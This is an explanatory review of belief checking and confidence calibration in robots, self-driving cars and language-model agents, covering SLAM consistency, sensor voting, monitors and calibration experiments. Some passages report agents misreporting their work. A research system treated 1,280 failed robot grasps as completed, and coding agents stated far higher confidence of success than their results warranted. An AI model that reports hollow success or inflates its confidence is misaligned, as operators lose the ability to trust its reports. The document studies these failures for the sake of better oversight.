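*A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building* (Julier and Uhlmann, 2001) proved that the standard method can fail this test even in a very simple case. A stationary vehicle with an uncertain heading measures the distance and direction of landmarks. Repeated sightings of a new landmark should give no information about the heading, because the landmark's position is also unknown. Yet the method reduces its stated uncertainty about the heading, so the map is always inconsistent. Julier and Uhlmann also simulated a moving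 vehicle, where the same problem seemed to arise but became apparent only after several hundred landmark updates, so a short trial would have missed it.

A program that underestimates the uncertainty in a robot's heading can greatly underestimate the errors in its map. If the heading is uncertain by 5°, the position of a landmark 20 m away is uncertain by about 1.75 m sideways. If the program wrongly reduces the heading uncertainty to 1°, the calculated sideways uncertainty is only 0.35 m. A typical error is then five times the calculated uncertainty, and the square of the ratio between them averages 25 instead of 1.

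An innovation test, which compares predicted sensor readings with actual ones, may not detect an error in a robot's heading. If the robot's heading estimate is off by 5°, it also maps a landmark 5° off in the same direction, so it still predicts correctly where the landmark will appear in its camera. To detect the error, it needs a reference from outside its own map, such as a compass or a surveyed landmark.

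Huang and colleagues traced the cause to how the standard method simplifies geometry. The true relationship between heading and landmark position is curved, and the method replaces it with a straight-line approximation that it recalculates whenever its estimates change. Successive approximations don't quite match, and the method treats the mismatch as information about the heading. Huang and colleagues instead calculated the approximations from the first estimate of each position and did not recalculate them later, which improved consistency in their simulations.

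Bailey, Nieto and colleagues (2006) had tried simpler remedies. They found that adding artificial noise or using a more refined approximation did not solve the problem. Keeping the heading uncertainty small kept the standard method consistent for a long time, although its stated uncertainty slowly became too low. This favours dividing a large map into smaller ones that each begin with little heading uncertainty.

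Another type of program, FastSLAM, keeps many guesses about the robot's path, discards those that fit the sensor readings poorly and copies those that fit well. *Consistency of the FastSLAM algorithm* (Bailey, Nieto and Nebot, 2006) found that it also becomes overconfident in the long run, regardless of how many guesses it keeps or how many landmarks there are. After enough rounds of copying, all the surviving guesses descend from a single early guess. They agree about the start of the path, even if that early guess was wrong, because the program has discarded the alternatives.

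Because the geometry is nonlinear, nobody can prove that a mapping program will be consistent in general. Researchers have to test each program against true positions, which a robot in operation does not have.

### Perception that starts from a prediction

Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, propose using prediction error to check a car's whole model of the road. In their design, called predictive processing, the car uses this model to predict each sensor's next reading, then updates the model according to the error. Most perception software instead infers objects from pixels, even though many different scenes can produce the same pixels.

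The car's vision software can use predictions to work out where to look for a lane marking that has partly worn away. Predictions can also settle what an object is. If the car can't tell whether an object is a bicycle or a pedestrian, it can keep both possibilities in its model. Bicycles usually move along with the traffic and pedestrians across it, so the two possibilities predict different positions in the next camera frame, and the car favours the one whose prediction has the smaller error.

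A large error activates a slower layer of software with more general knowledge. Suppose a self-driving car is following a van on a motorway when its camera reports a bicycle. The slower layer has stored the fact that bicycles are banned from motorways, so it infers that the bicycle is a picture painted on the van. This design gives weight to what the car has already learned, whereas the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 discarded an object's previous movements each time it reclassified the object.

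The slower layer also has to decide what caused a surprise:

- If only one sensor, or a group of similar sensors, disagrees with the prediction, the layer assumes a temporary fault and ignores those sensors briefly.
- If the disagreement has a lasting cause outside the car, such as sunlight in the cameras, the car can move into the shade of a truck.
- If many sensors disagree, the world model is probably wrong, and the car may have to rebuild it.

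These rules are sensible, but the first could lead the car to ignore the only sensor that has detected a pedestrian. Jha and colleagues call their paper purely conceptual and report no experiments, so it provides no evidence on how often this would happen.

They also identify a blind spot in the design. Suppose a car's perception system cannot detect red cars. The sensors report no red cars, the world model contains none, and the car correctly predicts that it will see none. The error goes unnoticed until the car hits a red car. Likewise, if a sensor places every object ten feet too far to the left, the world model could contain the same error and still predict the sensor's readings correctly.

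A system can sometimes infer the presence of an object it failed to detect because that object hides something else. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a car is tracking a vehicle ahead when the vehicle disappears. The car's perception has failed to detect a white truck against the clouds, but the disappearance contradicts the car's prediction that the vehicle would still be visible. The slower layer can guess that something is blocking the view, add a hidden vehicle to the model and change lanes as a precaution. If the truck had been the only other vehicle on the road, nothing would have disappeared and the car would have had no warning.

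Jha and colleagues therefore want developers to find such blind spots before deployment. They suggest simulating a few million miles of driving, including in rain and fog, and comparing the simulated world with the car's model of it. This should readily reveal that a car cannot see red vehicles, but it can't reveal blindness to something the simulator's programmers left out or drew unrealistically.

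A model that predicts well may still omit facts that matter for safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that two histories can lead to the same expected reward but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. For example, a delivery robot trained to predict journey times could learn that two corridors are equally fast without representing that one is often full of children.

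### What agreement between sources can prove

A system can also compare one source with another. This check can be strong when engineers understand how the sources fail, as in satellite navigation. A receiver needs signals from four satellites to calculate its position and correct its clock. With a fifth, it can check for errors, because any four of the five should give nearly the same position. With six, it can usually identify a faulty satellite.

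Aviation engineers call this integrity monitoring, and they specify it with three quantities. The alert limit is the largest position error allowed for an operation. The integrity risk is the permitted probability that the error exceeds that limit without a timely warning. During flight, the equipment calculates a third quantity, the protection level, which is a bound on the current error chosen so that the error exceeds it without warning no more often than the integrity risk allows. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the crew must not use the system for that operation.

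For a type of landing approach called APV-I, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets alert limits of 40 m horizontally and 50 m vertically, an integrity risk of two in ten million per approach, and a maximum warning time of ten seconds. In systems that broadcast satellite corrections to aircraft, the vertical protection level is 5.33 times the standard deviation that the equipment calculates for the vertical error. A normally distributed error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations about once in ten million times. If the standard deviation is 8 m, the protection level is 43 m, which is below the 50 m limit, and the approach can go ahead. If the standard deviation is 10 m, the protection level is 53 m and the crew has to use another procedure, even if the actual error at that moment is only one metre.

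This calculation relies on a fault model, a description of what can go wrong and how often. Engineers usually assume that each GPS satellite has about a one in 100,000 chance per hour of developing a serious fault without an alert. If faults are independent, the chance that two particular satellites both develop one in the same hour is about one in ten billion. The receiver can therefore check mainly for single faults. Engineers separately analyse anything that could affect many satellites at once, such as bad data from the ground.

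Engineers can state a satellite signal's likely error in metres, but they have no comparable fault model for a camera and a neural network, and no similar standard deviation for the belief that an object is a bicycle. The error rate depends on the scene, and nobody can list the scenes that cause errors. Jha and colleagues stress that image recognition is fragile, since a network that classifies an image correctly may misclassify several versions that differ by only a few pixels. As with separately built programs, tests cannot establish that perception systems fail independently, though Bloomfield and Rushby think tests can support modest confidence in independence and reveal signs against it.

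Common-mode failure can remove most of the benefit of voting. Suppose three door detectors are each wrong once in 100 sightings and the robot accepts the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 sightings. But if half of each detector's errors come from glare that makes all three fail together, the majority is wrong about once in 200 sightings, so adding two detectors only halves the error rate of a single one. During glare the vote is also unanimous, which makes the false belief look especially well supported.

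Jha and colleagues think that different kinds of sensor are more likely to fail independently than different programs that interpret the same sensor. But even different sensors can miss the same object. *Savvy* (2024) reports Tesla's explanation of a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a car on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, drove under a truck's trailer. Tesla said that the camera failed to detect the truck because it was white against a bright sky and rode high off the ground, and that the radar filtered it out as an overhead road sign. The filter was meant to prevent false braking. The trailer's height may have contributed to both errors.

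A majority vote can also be less accurate than its most accurate voter. Suppose one car at a junction has a clear view of a crossing and is wrong about pedestrians 1% of the time, while two others have poor views and are each wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 9% of the time.

Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, propose ranking vehicles by how well placed they are to judge. One vehicle ranks above another if it is at least as good in every respect, such as distance and viewing angle, and better in at least one. Under one of their rules, a vehicle changes its belief only when two vehicles that rank above it both contradict that belief. Some vehicles cannot be ranked against each other, because one may be closer while the other has a better angle. Saidi and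 colleagues also warn that sharing beliefs does not always make a group more reliable. Distance and angle are easy to measure, but a ranking based only on them could put a car with a muddy lens first.

A monitor that checks actions can also fail if it relies on the same information as the system it checks. Some proposed monitors for self-driving cars use the planner's own world model to test whether a planned manoeuvre is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if the perception system misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from that model, so the monitor will approve a path that hits them.

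Developers can give the monitor its own sensors and a simpler model that puts a safety box around every object without trying to identify it. This would help when the planner mistakes a child for a cardboard box, because the monitor would keep the vehicle clear of either. But the monitor and planner can also disagree when nothing is wrong, since the planner may have good reason to drive over a real cardboard box. Combining both sets of observations in one model reduces these disagreements, but an error in how the system combines them can then affect everything that relies on the model.

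### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A system that receives an input unlike its training data has reason to doubt its conclusions. Out-of-distribution detectors are programs that look for such inputs. One common type, an autoencoder, learns to compress training images into a short code and reconstruct them. It usually reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between an image and its reconstruction triggers an alarm. Jha and colleagues consider it prudent to use these detectors but regard them as weak evidence of safety, because changing a few pixels can often defeat them.

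These detectors also face a mathematical limit on what they can learn. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that, in general, a detector trained only on familiar data cannot approach the best achievable performance on every kind of unfamiliar data it might meet.

A detector cannot always recognize unfamiliar inputs, because they can look the same as familiar ones. Suppose a detector has trained on images of wooden doors and open doorways, and a glass door in dim light can look exactly like an open doorway. In one building, 10 of every 100 images with that appearance show glass doors, so accepting them all as familiar gives 10 errors and rejecting them all gives 90. In another building, 90 of the 100 show glass doors, so rejecting them all is better. The training data are the same in both cases and contain no glass doors, so the detector cannot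 learn from them which policy to follow.

Fang and colleagues also identified conditions under which detection is learnable. Their result rules out a detector that works for every possible change, but not one that works well for a restricted set of changes. Engineers who rely on such a detector need a reason to think the changes they will meet belong to that set.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be a detector of errors. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 sightings with these results:

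| Input | Correct beliefs | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 870 | 30 |
| Unfamiliar | 80 | 20 |

A detector that recognises unfamiliar images perfectly can still miss most of a system's false beliefs. For example, it might raise 100 alarms but catch only 20 of 50 false beliefs, with the other 80 alarms concerning beliefs that were true. A developer who tested only whether it recognised unfamiliar images would give it a perfect score.

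Developers can instead train a monitor to predict errors directly. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* describes such a method for vision systems, which often fail without warning. The monitor learns which kinds of images led to errors during training, then estimates the likely error on new images. This estimate is closer to what a user needs, but the monitor learns from past errors, so it has no examples of the errors that unfamiliar objects, such as a new kind of door, will cause.

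Testers need to know which of the system's beliefs were false to measure whether any such monitor works. They can then report what share of false beliefs the monitor caught and how often it interrupted correct work. The conformal guarantee for the two-armed robot's alarm covered only how often it interrupted correct work.

### Checking against the world

All these checks compare one piece of stored or received information with another. The robot can also act to get new evidence, for example by moving to see a door from another angle or by touching it. These actions avoid Roxanne's circular reasoning because their results depend on the door itself. If the door is shut, the robot's hand will touch it even if the map shows it as open.

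Suppose a robot is 82% confident that a door is open after one camera report. It then reaches into the doorway with a touch sensor that registers contact with probability 0.98 if the door is closed and 0.01 if it is open. The robot's confidence that the door is open rises to 99.6% if the sensor registers no contact and falls to 4% if it does.

An overconfident robot may keep its belief even after a check contradicts it. In the earlier example of a glass door, ten camera reports led the robot to put the chance that the way was blocked at one in 3.4 million. If a touch then registers contact, Bayes' rule raises that chance to only about one in 35,000, and the robot still concludes that the door is open. However, the robot had given contact a probability of only 1%, and a result that unlikely should make it question its model. A designer could have the robot stop whenever a touch contradicts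 the camera, whatever the calculated probability.

Reprocessing an old image helps a robot less than taking a new one. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) proposes a classifier that checks the image further when its first answer is doubtful. Suppose flowers tied to a bicycle's frame confuse a network that recognises cyclists. A slower reasoning process can check whether the image contains flowers and conclude that they do not affect whether the rider is a cyclist. This uses more of the information in the image, but it cannot recover anything the camera did not record.

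Checking a belief takes time, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 m every second, so it may have to act before it has finished checking. When it does, Salay and Czarnecki suggest choosing an action that is safe for every likely answer. In their example, a network classifies a person walking a bicycle, giving "cyclist" a probability of 55%, "pedestrian" 40% and "car" 5%. If these probabilities are well calibrated, an action that is safe for both a cyclist and a pedestrian will be safe at least 95% of the time. The car may drive more cautiously than necessary, and sometimes no single action will be safe for every likely answer.

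Whether a check is worth making depends on how likely the belief is to be false. If checking a door remotely takes 20 seconds and a wasted trip to a closed door takes four minutes, checking saves time only when the chance that the door is closed exceeds 20/240, or about 8%. A robot that is 95% confident the door is open should therefore skip the check. But if its confidence is unjustified, it will skip the checks that would have shown this, which is another reason to try a few doors at random.

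Some checks are too dangerous or destructive to make. A car must not test whether a shape is a person by touching it, and a laboratory that heats its only sample to find out whether it decomposes may have nothing left to use. The result of a robot's check, like a sighting, also becomes less reliable as time passes.

Software agents can often read back the result of an action with little effort, but they have to read something that depends on whether the action worked. *Agon* (2026), which describes a system that uses language models to carry out research, gives an example from robotics. A trained robot controller never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, yet every attempt was reported as completed normally. "Completed" apparently meant only that the attempt had run to its end, so the report would have been the same whether or not the robot touched the object.

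The research system's robotics experiments also produced videos that should have revealed the problem. They showed grippers closing on empty air and objects floating, but the system accepted them as ordinary evidence. *Agon* attributes this to the system having no internal model of what the results should look like. This is the developers' own account of failures they noticed, not a controlled test, so it does not show how common such failures are. It does show that observing the world is not enough if nothing compares the observation with the belief.

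The developers could have had the simulator record each contact between the gripper and the object, and counted an attempt as successful only if contact occurred. This would still miss some errors, because a gripper can touch an object without picking it up. If the task was to move the object to a shelf, the system should check whether the object is on the shelf.

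## Experiments on whether stated confidence matches success

A robot that cannot see a shelf can still report how confident it is that an object reached the shelf. To test how reliable such reports are, researchers record a system's stated confidence in many cases where they can establish the outcome, then compare the confidence with the outcomes.

### Three ways to score confidence

Suppose a system makes n predictions. Let c<sub>i</sub> be its confidence in prediction i, from 0 to 1, and let y<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.

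To find the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. In each bin B<sub>m</sub>, they compare the average confidence with the share of predictions that were right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (|B<sub>m</sub>| / n) · |acc(B<sub>m</sub>) − conf(B<sub>m</sub>)|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

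Brier = (1/n) · Σ<sub>i</sub> (c<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)²

Lower is better for both. A third metric, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every success ranks above every failure.

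In this invented example, three agents attempt the same ten tasks. All three succeed on the first six and fail on the last four.

| Task | Outcome | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | success | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | success | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| 4 | success | 60% | 95% | 70% |
| 5 | success | 60% | 95% | 70% |
| 6 | success | 60% | 95% | 30% |
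| 7 | failure | 60% | 85% | 70% |
| 8 | failure | 60% | 85% | 30% |
| 9 | failure | 60% | 85% | 30% |
| 10 | failure | 60% | 85% | 10% |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated but cannot discriminate, like the robot that assigned 80% confidence to every door. Agent B discriminates perfectly but is badly miscalibrated. Agent C is imperfect in both calibration and discrimination, but it is the most useful to someone who takes its stated confidence literally.

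The Brier score depends on both properties, so agent C does best on it. A system that always states its overall success rate p gets a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for agent A. Agent B's Brier score is worse than p(1 − p) for its own success rate, so its confidence scores are less accurate than that constant would be.

Agent B's fault is easier to repair than agent A's. With enough recorded outcomes, an engineer could replace 95% with a figure near 100% and 85% with a figure near zero. Agent A's successes and failures all have the same score, so no such replacement could separate them.

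Chance also affects these measures when there are few cases. If a perfectly calibrated agent attempted 100 tasks, with its confidence spread evenly over ten bins, its measured calibration error would still average about 0.10.

### Overconfident image classifiers

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks choosing between two classes usually gave well-calibrated probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that this was not true of newer networks. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images of 100 kinds of object, a five-layer network of an older design had a calibration error of 4.9%, while a more accurate 110-layer network had an error of 16.5%.

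Larger networks tended to be more overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident in those answers. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities got worse. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved what causes the overconfidence.

They did find a simple correction. A network calculates a raw score z<sub>k</sub> for each possible answer k, then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T, the temperature:

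q<sub>k</sub> = exp(z<sub>k</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

Suppose a door detector gives "open" a score of 4, "ajar" 2 and "closed" 0. Without scaling, the probability of "open" is 87%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of T = 2 lowers it to 67%. "Open" is still the top answer, so accuracy stays the same. Engineers choose the T that makes the right answers most probable in a set of labelled cases kept out of training.

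Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A method that adjusts about 10,000 numbers raised the error to 25.5%, because it fitted quirks in the small set of labelled images used to tune it. Guo and colleagues assumed throughout that the labelled images and the test images came from the same source.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested how well calibration holds up when test images differ from training images. They distorted test photographs in 16 ways, including blurring, at five levels of strength. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, whichever method they used to estimate uncertainty. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and slightly distorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply with stronger distortion, because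 the temperature was chosen on undistorted images and stayed fixed as the network became more overconfident.

In another test, Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the categories in the data that networks used to predict whether people would click on advertisements. Temperature scaling then gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points, generally performed best as conditions changed, although their calibration also worsened. Five networks provided most of the benefit. The best method for handwritten digits was hard to get working on larger problems. Most networks trained on digits assigned high confidence to their predictions on images that contained no digits.

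### Coding agents that expect to succeed

An agent's confidence in a long task concerns the result of many steps rather than a single answer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured this confidence on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent has to modify an existing software project. The required changes average 107 lines across four files, and automated tests check whether they work.

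Each model attempted the tasks, and a second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success at different times:

- Before the work, the copy could read the task and the project, but could not run or change any code.
- During the work, it reviewed the agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it reviewed the finished change.

In a variant of the final review, the instructions told the copy to search for bugs before giving an estimate.

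| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

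All three models were heavily overconfident. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate but succeeded on 35% of 100 tasks, a gap much larger than the sampling error of about ten percentage points either way. Its estimates had Brier scores between 0.31 and 0.40, worse than the 0.23 it would have scored by stating 35% for every task. The other two models' estimates also scored worse than a constant equal to each model's success rate, whether they were made before the work, after it, or even after a search for bugs.

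Suppose an operator accepts every change with an estimate of at least 70% and sends the others to a person. The operator would accept 72% of the failed changes after an ordinary review, but only 45% after a bug search.

The estimates were also poor at distinguishing successful changes from failed ones. When one of each was compared, an ordinary review after the work scored the successful change higher only slightly more than half the time. Estimates made before the work did a little better for all three models, although the copy had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from how difficult the task is. In one case, the copy first put the chance of success at 45% because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a tidy solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

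The experiment is too small to confirm that estimates made before the work are better than those made afterwards. GPT's 95% interval for AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards, and Claude's intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. All four intervals are compatible with estimates that contain almost no information about success.

Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% after a quarter of the steps to 17% after three quarters. The estimates fell more in successful attempts (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), so the decline was not evidence that the model had noticed something wrong. An operator who stopped the attempts with the largest falls would have tended to stop the ones more likely to succeed.

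### What a search for bugs adds

Telling the reviewer to search for bugs reduced the average estimates by 12 to 15 points. It also lowered calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one task, the agent had to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier, and its change failed. An ordinary reviewer had seen a sensible one-line addition and given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-searching reviewer gave it 25% because it noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out of the results.

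However, these models failed most of the tasks, so lowering every estimate would improve calibration even if the reviewer had found nothing useful. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared the reductions for successful and failed changes. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for successes and 12 for failures, which suggests that the search lowered its confidence without helping it distinguish successes from failures.

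Platt scaling, a simple rescaling that fits two numbers to past outcomes, did better for GPT, reducing its calibration error to 0.01. Kaddour and colleagues do not say whether they fitted these numbers on separate tasks. If they used the same tasks, the method would automatically have matched the average confidence to the success rate. GPT's original scores also distinguished successes from failures so poorly that most of the rescaled scores would lie near 35%. Like agent A's scores in the invented example, they would be well calibrated but would do little to help an operator choose which changes to check.

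The search may have been more informative for the other models. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failures and 5 for successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Neither difference was statistically significant. The search also raised the cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents.

Agreement between models was a poor substitute for a better review. Before the work began, all three models agreed 87% of the time on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct.

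Newer models have since replaced all three. Rabanser and colleagues tested some newer models, but on customer-service and research tasks, so their results do not show how overconfident those models are about their own code.

### Using the record of a whole run

An engineer can also estimate confidence without asking the agent for it. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each one. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, used these probabilities to calculate 48 figures for each run. The figures describe how the probabilities changed between steps, how much they varied within a step, what they were at the start and end, and how long the run was. A logistic regression then combined them:

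confidence = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of 48 figures, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The method learns the weights w and the constant b from runs with known outcomes. Zhang and colleagues chose this simple formula because they had at most 500 runs for each benchmark. More complex neural networks performed less consistently with so little data.

The next table compares three approaches: asking the agent for its confidence, applying temperature scaling to the token probabilities of its last step, and using a selection of the 48 figures.

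| Benchmark | Measure | Stated confidence | Last step, rescaled | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | ECE | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | AUROC | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | ECE | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| | AUROC | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| HLE (very difficult expert questions) | ECE | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| | AUROC | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The whole-run method separated correct from incorrect answers clearly better on SimpleQA and GPQA. On HLE, calibration error fell sharply but AUROC hardly changed, so most of the gain there probably came from lowering the scores overall. The 0.03 figure is also less certain because a language model judged whether each answer was correct, and it agreed with human experts on only 90–95% of the cases they checked.

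Zhang and colleagues also trained the method on one benchmark and applied it to another. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, a version trained on SimpleQA worked about as well as one trained on HotpotQA itself. On HLE, a version trained on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro had a calibration error of 0.50, compared with 0.03 for one trained on HLE. AUROC was about 0.64 in both cases. The version trained on MMLU-Pro therefore ranked runs equally well, but its scores were at the wrong level, perhaps because agents answer far more MMLU-Pro questions correctly than HLE questions.

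Training on more varied tasks improved calibration. A version trained on seven benchmarks had a calibration error of 0.12 on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that was not in its training data. A version trained on GAIA itself had an error of 0.14, but it was better at distinguishing successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.65.

The method requires access to token probabilities. In these experiments it scored only finished runs, so it could help an operator decide whether to accept an answer, but not whether to stop an agent before it did something harmful.

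### Training confidence against the outcome

An agent needs to estimate its chance of success during a task so that it can stop or ask for help in time. Damani and colleagues (2025) trained language models to state their confidence in single answers, using a reward derived from the Brier score. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extended the idea to tasks with many steps. At every step, the agent stated how likely it was to complete the whole task, and it was trained by comparing each of these estimates with the eventual outcome.

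If c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward for a step is

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

Suppose the true chance of success is p. The average reward is then

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

An agent's average score is highest when its stated confidence equals its chance of success. If that chance is 20%, an agent that states 20% scores 0.84 on average, and one that states 90% scores 0.35.

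Hathidara trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents explore through text. Training ran for 120 rounds, and in each round the agent attempted four tasks, six times each. Hathidara compared four versions of the reward, each with an extra term to spread out the confidence scores or keep them away from 0 and 100%. After training, the agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version, while its success rate stayed at about 20%. Training the agent only to write its confidence in the required format did not improve calibration.

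Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeded. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed ones usually lasted longer. A constant confidence of 5.7% would have had almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, which is at best only slightly better.

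Training did improve how well confidence early in a task distinguished successes from failures. AUROC for the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. An operator could use such scores to decide which tasks to give the agent.

The scores were less useful for detecting that a particular attempt had gone wrong. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no significant improvement. Training had made the agent better at identifying difficult tasks, but not at identifying its own mistakes. In a second text-based environment, early estimates did become better at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task, but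 Hathidara could not establish whether the calibration reward caused this.

Over whole attempts, a score that simply decreased with every step separated successes from failures better than the trained agents' stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 compared with 0.74 to 0.80. The score worked because long attempts usually failed. It gave no information during the first few steps, when stopping a failing attempt would save the most work.

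### From successful tasks to true beliefs

The experiments with agents compare confidence with success on a whole task, which doesn't depend only on whether the agent's beliefs are true. A coding agent might misunderstand why a program crashes and still write a change that passes the tests, while a household agent might know where every object is but fail because it runs out of time.

Suppose a task succeeds only if ten beliefs are all true, and each has an independent 95% chance of being true. A perfectly calibrated agent would then state about 60% confidence in success. Each belief is much more reliable than that figure suggests, and an operator couldn't tell from it which belief to check first.

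Hathidara's training method mixes true and false beliefs in the same way. It counts every step of a failed attempt as a failure, including steps that the agent took for good reasons. Hathidara defends this by arguing that a long task has many valid solutions, so there is often no single correct action at a given step. That is reasonable for actions, but a mug in a simulated kitchen has a definite position. Experimenters could interrupt the agent at random, ask where the mug is and how sure it is, and compare its answers with the simulator's record. The resulting calibration error would measure how well the agent's confidence matched the accuracy of its beliefs about the kitchen, whether or not it completed the task.

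Rescaling an agent's confidence scores in one environment may not make them accurate in another. Suppose an operator rescales a coding agent's scores on projects where it succeeds 35% of the time, then uses it on harder projects where it succeeds 10% of the time. If the scores stay near 35%, they are about 25 points too high. Like the conformal threshold for a set of doors, the correction is valid only if the new cases resemble the old ones. The results from MMLU-Pro and HLE suggest that even when the ranking still holds in a new environment, the operator may have to readjust the level of the scores.

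This takes a fair number of outcomes from the new environment. Measuring a success rate of about 35% to within ten points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 90 tasks, and checking whether the agent's confidence scores are accurate at each level takes many more. Someone also has to establish those outcomes independently. If the operator takes them from the agent's own reports of success, the new correction will repeat Roxanne's mistake with her fuel gauge.

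## Experiments on beliefs about unfamiliar or changing environments

Experimenters can use simulated worlds, where they know the truth, to test what agents believe in unfamiliar or changing surroundings. A common design puts the agent somewhere its training misleads it, such as a room where the red key does not open the red door. Another changes the environment without warning, so that a key that has worked twenty times stops working. Experimenters then measure whether the agent's beliefs come to match the facts, and how long this takes.

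These experiments also need a comparison agent that lacks only the component under test. An agent that fails after a change may be holding an outdated belief, but it may also have run out of steps or never known how to do the task.

### Agents that keep believing what they expected

An agent looking for a knife may read that there is one on the countertop, then write "I still need to find a knife" and search elsewhere. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) call this observational neglect. They found it was the main kind of error in failed runs in ALFWorld, the text-based household simulation that Hathidara also used.

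To find out what agents believed at such moments, they collected 100 cases from two trained agents. One had learned by imitating successful runs, the other by reinforcement learning, which rewards success. The team added a yes-or-no question to the record of each run, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and read the raw scores ℓ that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. They then calculated

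A = y · [(ℓ<sub>yes</sub> − ℓ<sub>no</sub>) − (ℓ⁰<sub>yes</sub> − ℓ⁰<sub>no</sub>)]

Here ℓ⁰ is the score when the model sees the question without the record. Subtracting it corrects for a general preference for one answer. y is 1 if the true answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no", so a positive A means the model leans towards the truth. Suppose there is a knife on the countertop, and the model scores "yes" at 2.0 and "no" at 3.5 with the record, and at 1.0 and 1.5 without it. Then A is (−1.5) − (−0.5) = −1, so the model leans towards the false belief that there is no knife.

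The team measured A at three moments. Before the agent acted, A was close to zero on average. After it acted but before it saw the result, A was strongly negative, because the agent had formed a false expectation. After it saw the result, A rose slightly but stayed negative. Wang, Leong and colleagues call this belief inertia.

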